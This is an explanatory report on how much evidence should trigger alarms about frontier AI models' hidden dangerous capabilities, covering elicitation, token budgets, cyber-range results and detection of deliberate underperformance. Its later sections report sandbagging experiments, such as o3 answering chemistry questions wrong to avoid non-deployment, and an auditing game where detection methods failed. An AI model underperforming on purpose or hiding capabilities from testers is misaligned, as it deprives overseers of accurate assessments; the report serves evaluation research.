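# How much evidence should trigger an alarm about a frontier AI model's latent capabilities

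## What an alarm about a latent capability is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test each new model for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and some governments run their own tests. The results influence whether a company releases a model, how closely it guards it, and sometimes whether it keeps training it. But a test shows only what the testers got the model to do, and later users may get it to do more. Developers and governments therefore must decide how much evidence of a dangerous ability is enough to act on when the tests may have missed part of that ability.

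Suppose a developer builds a copy of a company's network, puts a file on a protected server and instructs a new model to steal it. In fifty attempts, the model never reaches the file. It may lack the skill, or the testers may have stopped each attempt after an hour when the task needed six, given the model poor tools, or used a version whose safety training made it refuse such requests. The score is zero out of fifty in every case, and the developer still has to decide how to treat the model.

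A *latent capability* is something a model could do with some realistic prompt, tool set, budget or further training, whether or not a test has shown it. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Testers write better prompts, allow more computing time, train the model further on the task, or improve the *scaffolding*, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, testers run the model at its highest settings, use a version that rarely refuses, and add the best scaffolds available. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving after the test. The *elicitation gap* is what a capable, motivated user could draw out beyond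 the test result. A model may widen this gap by recognising a test and understating what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for evaluations that still work on models that do this.

A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. An *evidentiary threshold* is how strong the evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold must be before someone has to act. Raising an alarm means formally finding that the evidence has reached the evidentiary threshold. An alarm about a latent capability does not rest on a test in which the model clearly did the dangerous thing.

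Developers set out such thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a Critical level for each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm and a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists capability thresholds alongside the safety measures Anthropic plans to take on its own and those it recommends for the whole industry. Most developers' frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges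 large developers to publish one and comply with it.

### The same danger, different proof

A developer that has defined a dangerous capability must still set an evidentiary threshold, which is how much evidence of the capability it requires before acting. Imagine two companies that differ only in this threshold. Both adopt part of OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability: the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Both test similar models against ten such systems, and each model breaks two and comes close on three more. The first company acts only if a test shows that the model meets the definition. It judges that two systems are not "many" and carries on as before. The second company asks whether a better scaffold might have turned the near misses into successes, cannot rule that out, and tightens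 its security that week.

Real developers word their standards just as differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve frameworks and quotes Amazon's commitment to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced precautions for Astra, a model then in development, because the company could not rule out the Critical level. This rule-out standard calls for action on much weaker evidence than Amazon's wording does.

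Developers have put far more work into defining dangerous capabilities than into saying what evidence would show that a model has them. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds. Yet *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions. OpenAI relies on preset test scores together with a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will be decisive. This is reasonable, because a test that separates safe from dangerous models this year may be too easy for all of them next year. But Anthropic also concedes that people may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. A framework that sets a precise capability threshold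 without stating how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed it leaves much of the decision to the people who read the results.

### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith could break into most of the houses in a town but may never be inclined to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares two models on both. Astra was clearly better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI then gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where, as bait, they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The more capable model was therefore less inclined to misbehave, at least under those conditions, with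 the usual cyber safeguards switched off. But a score of zero on a propensity test is open to the same doubt as a failed hacking test, because it records only what the model did on that occasion.

A model's propensities matter a great deal if the worry is that the model itself will act against its operators. Good propensities offer less reassurance about misuse, because a criminal who uses the model supplies the intent, and a thief who obtains its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) may be able to strip out its safety training. At Google's lower threshold for models that might evade oversight, the company can accept the risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have the harmful propensities, but it makes no such general allowance for misuse.

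Risk is the likelihood and size of actual harm, which depends on safeguards and users as well as on the model. Google first assesses "inherent risk", without protective measures, and then "residual risk", with them. To assess residual risk, it considers how well the measures work, how widely it will release the model, whether similar models are already public, and how often people have attempted the misuse in question. A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, judged that Astra was at the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

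Capability thresholds are a compromise between setting thresholds by risk and setting them by the computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct approach in principle. Aviation regulators use them when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI developers have no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate the probabilities. Computing power is much easier to measure but is a poor guide to risk, since some smaller models may be dangerous and many large ones harmless. Capabilities are also only "an indirect proxy for risk", as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so an alarm about a capability is a weaker statement than a forecast of harm. It means that someone has found reason to believe the model could do a dangerous thing, and it leaves open whether anyone will manage to use the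 model that way.

### What an alarm can set off

The mildest response to an alarm is more testing, which takes time and money but doesn't restrict anyone's use of the model. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can then ask for a "deep dive" with outside evaluators, human experts or laboratory studies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one demanding kind of test, a threat simulation for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulated sequence of an attack's core steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

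The next step is to strengthen safeguards, which include training the model to refuse more reliably, monitoring how people use it, checking who those users are, and protecting its weights from theft. Some of these safeguards affect ordinary customers. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

A developer can also notify a government. Google aims to share information with the authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This condition is demanding because it requires the developer to judge risk as well as capability. OpenAI involved government agencies at an earlier stage, when it announced that they would help test a model whose level it had not yet determined.

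Restricted release goes further, because the developer lets only some people use the model or certain functions of it. For example, OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to other defenders.

A severe response to an alarm is to pause training. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence about Astra and partly because of a security incident with other models. The company also held back its largest planned run for longer. Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain conditions for halting development, and nine contain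 conditions for halting deployment.

The order is only rough. A telephone call to a ministry costs less than a new monitoring system, and a long restriction on sales may hurt a company more than a short pause. Still, the responses at the two ends differ enormously in the expense and harm they cause if the alarm is false.

### Standards of proof

Courts have long required stronger evidence for more serious consequences. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a police officer may briefly stop a person on *reasonable suspicion*, which requires specific facts that point to wrongdoing, though they can fall well short of making it probable. A civil court awards damages on the *balance of probabilities*, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal court convicts only on proof *beyond reasonable doubt*. The same facts can justify a stop but not a conviction,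 because an officer who stops the wrong person can let them go after a few minutes, while nobody can give back years in prison.

Developers can reason in the same way. One unexpected success in a hacking test might be good reason to test for another week but weak grounds for stopping a training run. If a company required near-certainty before every response, its testers could not run the tests needed to reach that certainty. A single odd result could shut down months of work if suspicion were enough to trigger any response. The frameworks already grade responses to some extent. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal determination, and its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend the least disruptive action that still reduces the risk.

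However, legal standards of proof are a poor guide to how much evidence each response should require. Criminal courts demand so much proof because a wrongful conviction harms the accused, and the public accepts that some guilty people will go free as a result. A high bar for AI alarms protects the developer, while the harm from a missed danger would fall mostly on other people. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The most severe responses also tend to go with the most dangerous abilities, so the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from failing to act rise together. A pause therefore doesn't necessarily need proof beyond reasonable doubt. OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra on evidence much closer to reasonable suspicion.

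Courts must also decide who bears the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence is inconclusive. A safety framework that requires action only after someone has shown a danger similarly puts the burden on whoever claims the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed reversing that burden for the company's most advanced training runs. Developers would have to produce a structured, documented argument about safety before they could continue.

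## Why tests can understate what a model can do

Nobody can measure a model's full elicitation gap, because that would require knowing everything future users will try. Testers can only improve one part of a test, run it again and see how much the score changes. If better tools raise a model's score from 20% to 35%, the first test understated the model's ability by at least 15 percentage points, and another improvement might raise the score further.

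Ordinary choices about how to run a test can make a model look less capable than it is, even when it does its best. Some models may also underperform on purpose.

### Prompts, refusals and tools

The wording of a question can affect how well a model answers it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to ask the same question in several ways, so that the score depends less on any one phrasing.

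When a model fails a long task, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is poor instructions or poor ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that an OpenAI model failed at hacking exercises. It wasted time on slow commands, misjudged the time limits on its tools, and gave up early and guessed. They attribute this to the model's general weakness at long tasks. Another tester might have suspected the instructions, rewritten them and tried again. Testers can also exclude failures they blame on the test itself, but METR warns in its guide to such testing that this overestimates the model's ability if some of those failures were genuine.

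Refusals can hide an ability completely. Wallace and colleagues studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. The version meant for release scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training to stop the refusals and make it better at biology, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

Testers usually deal with refusals by using a version of the model trained to comply, or by switching off the safeguards around it. For a closed model, an outside tester normally needs the developer's help to do either. Sometimes persistence is enough. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, simply asked again a few times, as it recounts in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open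 Weight Models on Cyber?*

Missing tools lower a model's score when it has to do from memory what a user would look up or calculate. Testers can fix this by giving the model the tools a real user would have, though not every tool helps with every task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to its no longer refusing and to web browsing. Browsing barely helped in the hacking exercises, where the model didn't try it 74% of the time and found something helpful only 4% of the time.

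### Scaffolding and repeated attempts

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, old commands and their results use up that limit, and a poor scaffold then ends the attempt early or drops information the model still needs. A better scaffold summarizes the older material so the model can continue. More elaborate scaffolds divide the task among several copies of the model.

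The uplift from scaffolding varies a great deal. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dividing the work improved hacking performance, but they used simpler scaffolds themselves. One had gpt-oss propose several possible next steps and pick the best. None of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points on hacking challenges. This result applies to those scaffolds and that model, and is weak evidence about scaffolds that nobody had yet built for it.

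Too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of letting models answer more than once while keeping the scaffold the same. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five times on each task in five benchmarks. Each model could submit new answers until it ran out of budget or began repeating itself. Compared with the first answer alone, this raised the average success rate by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's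 Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. Whether a test should give such feedback depends on the danger being tested for. A hacker can run an attack and see at once if it works, while someone following a laboratory protocol often has no quick check. Counting a task as solved if any answer was right can also overstate the model's ability, since a user without feedback may not know which answer to trust. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback.

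Testers can also divide the same computing budget among several attempts. Replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones, and counting a success in any of them, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added less than three points to the average and lowered the scores of the three newest models. Testers therefore can't rely on more attempts alone to show what a model can do, because each attempt may be too short to solve the problem.

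The number of attempts a test should allow also depends on the attacker's situation. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws on its own machines. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could hardly fail hundreds of times before succeeding.

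### Computing budgets

Most tests cap how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write in one attempt. A model working with tools uses tokens to reason, write commands and read the results. When it reaches the cap, the tester records a failure, even if one more command would have completed the task.

Token caps in tests used to matter little, because models lost track of the task in long attempts and gained little from extra tokens. That changed in cybersecurity with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

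The success rate in these tests rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In symbols, *S* ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*, where *S* is the success rate, *T* the number of tokens, and *b* the gain from one doubling. AISI illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over five points, and the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. The relationship can't hold forever, because no score exceeds 100%, but it explains why success rates can keep rising at budgets far above the usual ones.

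The benefit is much smaller in some fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, keeping each model and its scaffold unchanged:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
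| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them improved by about 25% when the budget rose from only 1 million tokens to 10 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing from a budget six hundred times larger. They may have lacked the medical knowledge, though McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out a fault in their scaffold or grading.

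A fixed cap on tokens understates a model's ability most on the hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. For a task that takes a person a minute, a model needs thousands of tokens; for an hour's task it needs millions, and for a week's work, billions. A cap of a few million tokens is therefore enough for short tasks but cuts the model off on long ones, which are often the most important for judging danger.

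AISI measures a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If that continues, a test with a fixed token cap will understate each new generation's ability by more than the last.

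A low token cap is still useful for comparing models over time. AISI limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens for this reason, and explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Such tests can show how quickly models are improving, but they are a poor way to measure the most a model can do.

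### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known test of long attacks is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development.

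| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (Anthropic) | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from AISI's later report. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported AISI's first count as two out of ten. The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By August, the best closed models had finished in six and seven out of ten attempts.

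The same checkpoint can score lower on a test when it has a smaller token budget. No model has completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions for any model in the table. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 steps on average with the full budget, and that its average was still rising when the tokens ran out. AISI expected it to get further with more tokens, so the three successes in ten were a lower bound on what that checkpoint could do.

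With the same budget of 100 million tokens, the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference with so few attempts. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done, so the improvement is probably real.

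The newer checkpoint was in effect a different model, so its improvement should not count as part of the first test's elicitation gap. More effort on the old checkpoint might not have produced the same result. But people who read a score for "Mythos Preview" may not know which version it came from. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that some comparisons putting the model close to GPT-5.5 had used an earlier version, which was in fact close. A developer that relies on an early test needs to repeat it on the version it plans to release.

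McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average progress levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of the full 32 steps. Three of the five models they examined on this network were still improving at the token limit. A plateau is better evidence of a model's ceiling than a score that is still rising, though the newer checkpoint might have got further with a different scaffold.

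"The Last Ones" could also overstate the danger to a real company. Nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. AISI has since built harder networks, including the one in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A generous budget makes a test a better measure of what the model can do in that setting without making the setting more realistic.

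### Further training as a test

Better prompts and bigger budgets don't change the model itself. Someone who has the weights can go further and train the model to get better at a harmful task. A tester who wants to know what such a person could achieve has to train it too.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker with good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained private versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its High threshold in both fields.

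The training clearly improved gpt-oss in biology. The model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The two scored about the same on outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The training made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model couldn't complete any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High level, and the company published the weights.

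This test provides far stronger evidence than a test of the released version would have, because the released version would have scored zero on some of the biology questions merely by refusing them. It is also evidence that an attacker with similar or smaller resources, using similar methods at the time, could not have pushed the model to the High level.

The worst-case test of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues shows the worst that one well-equipped team could produce in the time it had, so it cannot set an upper limit on what anyone will ever do with the weights. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better scaffolds, or combining gpt-oss with other models, might have improved the results. Retraining the model on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out might also have added knowledge that their method could not. The comparison with o3 is uncertain too,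 because if OpenAI had underestimated o3, a model that scored just below it could still have been dangerous.

### How hard testers should try

How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on whose effort the test should imitate. On one view, they should work about as hard as a plausible attacker would. On the other, they should aim for the best result anyone is likely to get from the model during its lifetime.

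The argument for limiting testers to a plausible attacker's skills is that a capability matters only if someone who would misuse it can reach it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice probably has. Testers who always use the skills of a leading laboratory may find dangers that the people they worry about couldn't reach, and restrict useful models for no benefit. METR (2024) proposed a testing protocol that it said was meant not to be overly conservative.

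Testers can also use this view to decide when to stop. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, this figure is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would stop near the lowest point, and a tester imitating that attacker could do the same. To find the model's limit, a tester would have to continue until extra tokens stopped producing new successes.

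Testing a model against a plausible attacker is difficult because the attacker's means change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better scaffolding can increase the threat from an unchanged model. Tokens also become cheaper, so more people can afford a large token budget.

The cost of tokens is already a weak barrier to a single attack. A full 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Testers spend more mainly because they need to run many tasks many times to estimate a success rate, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. The two views should therefore agree on large token budgets. They differ more over expensive efforts, such as spending millions of dollars to train a model further.

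Someone who trains a published model to stop refusing can share the new version with people who could not have made it themselves. Wallace and colleagues cite several such "uncensored" versions of open models that were already public. A test designed around the skills of a typical novice would understate what a novice could do with the model, because the novice would start from the expert's version.

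A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a mistake. It can repeat the tests when a better scaffold appears, watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Testing against today's plausible attackers is reasonable for such a model if the developer repeats the tests and keeps the weights secure.

Releasing the weights removes most of these options. Anyone can copy the model, run it where nobody is watching and remove its safety training. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when the model has dangerous capabilities. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also notes that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. The developer therefore has only one chance to decide, and it has to consider everyone who may work on the model for as long as copies exist. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*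 (2025) partly addresses this by calling for tests of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify an open model.

The strongest objection is that testers can't use the methods of three years from now. If a developer had to rule out every future improvement before releasing a model, it might never release one. It can instead test with the best methods available today and leave a margin for later ones. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that tests can justify confidence in a model's safety only if several key assumptions hold. Developers should state those assumptions explicitly, including, for an open model, how much better future users will be than the testers at eliciting its capabilities.

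Developers can also argue that a release adds little if similar models are already public. OpenAI gave this argument some weight for gpt-oss, because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still make open models dangerous.

Testers don't always have the time or access they need to assess a model before its weights are released. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their first findings on 23 July, having run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. In an earlier comparison of open and closed models, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, and it acknowledged that it had probably underestimated them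 slightly. This approach was acceptable for tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights would need a more demanding test.

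## Models that underperform on purpose

Poor prompts, missing tools and small budgets lower a model's score even when it does its best. A model may also sandbag, meaning it underperforms on purpose. A sandbagging model could have scored higher on the same test with the same tools and budget.

### How a model comes to sandbag

A company that wanted to avoid stronger safeguards could train its model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the prompt contained a secret password. Developers could also cause such underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that a shallow attempt to erase dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may replace open refusals with quiet underperformance.

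A prompt may tell the model to underperform. Testers who have the model's weights can deal with this fairly easily, because they can see and delete any instruction the model receives. Those who can only reach the model through its developer's servers may not see every instruction.

A model may also underperform for its own ends, without being asked. It would have to infer that a high score leads to something it is disposed to avoid, such as retraining or restrictions, and that failing would prevent this. Researchers have few natural examples of this behaviour, so they mostly study models they have trained or prompted to imitate it.

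Testers can see when a model refuses a task, so they can count refusals and work around them. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, looks like inability. Poor elicitation also produces failures that look like inability, and the difference may appear only when testers improve the test. If a bad scaffold or a small budget was holding the model back, it does better when testers fix the problem, while a sandbagging model can keep failing.

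### Why more runs do not help

Suppose a developer will raise an alarm if a model solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model could solve 80% of them. If the model does its best, its score will differ from 80% only by luck. The typical difference is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true success rate and *n* is the number of attempts, or 4 percentage points with 100 attempts and 0.4 points with 10,000.

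Now suppose the model fails on purpose often enough to score 45%. More attempts again reduce the random error from about 5 points to half a point, but the score stays 35 points below the model's ability, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong number.

The size of the error also depends on how capable the model is. If a model that can solve a share *p* of the tasks sandbags just enough to keep its score from exceeding some level *c* below the alarm line, its score is too low by max(0, *p* − *c*). With *c* at 45%, the score is accurate for a model that can solve 30% of the tasks, 35 points too low for one that can solve 80%, and 50 points too low for one that can solve 95%. The scores are therefore most misleading for the models that ought to trigger an alarm. A poor scaffold also causes an error that more runs can't remove, but that error doesn't depend on where the developer set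 the alarm line.

Sandbagging would also make a plateau weaker evidence of a model's limit, because a model aiming for 45% would stop improving there no matter how many tokens it could use.

### What models do when a high score has a cost

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that the leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on some tests but not others, and could lower their performance to resemble a weaker system. Those models are long out of date, but the result established that a model can score low on a dangerous task while scoring normally on everything else.

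In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on tests in which models could read that a high score would count against them, though nobody had asked them to score low. In one test, OpenAI's o3 learned that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry exam, and deliberately answered some questions wrong. The two organisations also trained models not to act covertly. According to the September 2025 paper highlights of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this training substantially reduced covert behaviour, but part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

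These experiments gave the models a motive to underperform. AISI's December 2025 trends report looked at whether models sandbag without being given one. According to the summary in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but there was not yet evidence of any attempting it spontaneously.

A planted motive works only if the model believes it. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model they had prompted to act as if it had a hidden goal. The model never sandbagged when given the questions alone, but it sandbagged on 43% of them when they added a note saying that testers would treat a high score as a sign of dangerous ability. It often doubted the note and answered honestly. After they trained the model on invented documents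 that made the penalty for high scores credible, the sandbagging rate rose to 96%.

The jump from 43% to 96% is a reason for caution about tests that find no sandbagging. A model that suspects the stated penalty is a trick may do its best and look honest, even though it would hold back if it believed the threat. The experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do this, because the researchers had given this one its role. They had first looked for natural examples of the broader behaviour, in which a model hides its goals when it suspects oversight. They tested 13 open-weight models in situations that threatened the model or its developer, and found none that hid its goals. Haroen and colleagues caution that a null result from their method would not show that a model lacks the tendency.

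Developers now check their own models for sandbagging. Anthropic found very little of it in Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Finding little sandbagging is reassuring to the extent that the developers' methods would have caught a model that was hiding something.

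### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran a blind test of detection methods. A red team of three or four people chose the tasks and prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of similar size received the models and their scores and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, hacking, hard science questions and noughts and crosses.

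The red team could prove that its two sandbagging models were holding back, because each had a password that restored its ability. The blue team didn't know the passwords, but it had a small, trustworthy model for comparison. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, when it could also train the models. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each harmless one.

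| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

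The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confidence, but the estimates also pointed in the wrong direction. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of its tasks.

The team spent much of the first phase reading the models' answers, partly with AI tools that searched for suspicious mistakes. One tool flagged Baobab, in part because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50% that it might have been deliberate. The team also suspected Yew, which kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the trustworthy comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and mistook ordinary weakness for deceit. Cedar's answers contained no clues. The game therefore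 showed that training can make a model underperform without leaving visible signs in its answers.

Changing the prompt misled the team further, because harmless models often improved just as much as sandbagging ones, and each model responded to different prompts. The team had expected unusual improvement only from sandbagging models, and had included some prompts, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. The method did raise Oak's hacking score by 8 points, which led the team to flag it correctly. The team also tried to get the models to incriminate themselves, but failed.

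Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish models told to be honest from models told to be dishonest. The probes gave raised readings for Cedar across many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they wrongly made Maple look suspicious because the team had compared Maple's readings with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team couldn't tell which readings to believe and mostly set the probes aside, even though they would have improved its answers.

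In the second phase, the team trained every model except Yew on a single correct solution to a task and then retested it on that task. This restored Cedar's performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for the hacking task, where Oak was sandbagging. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

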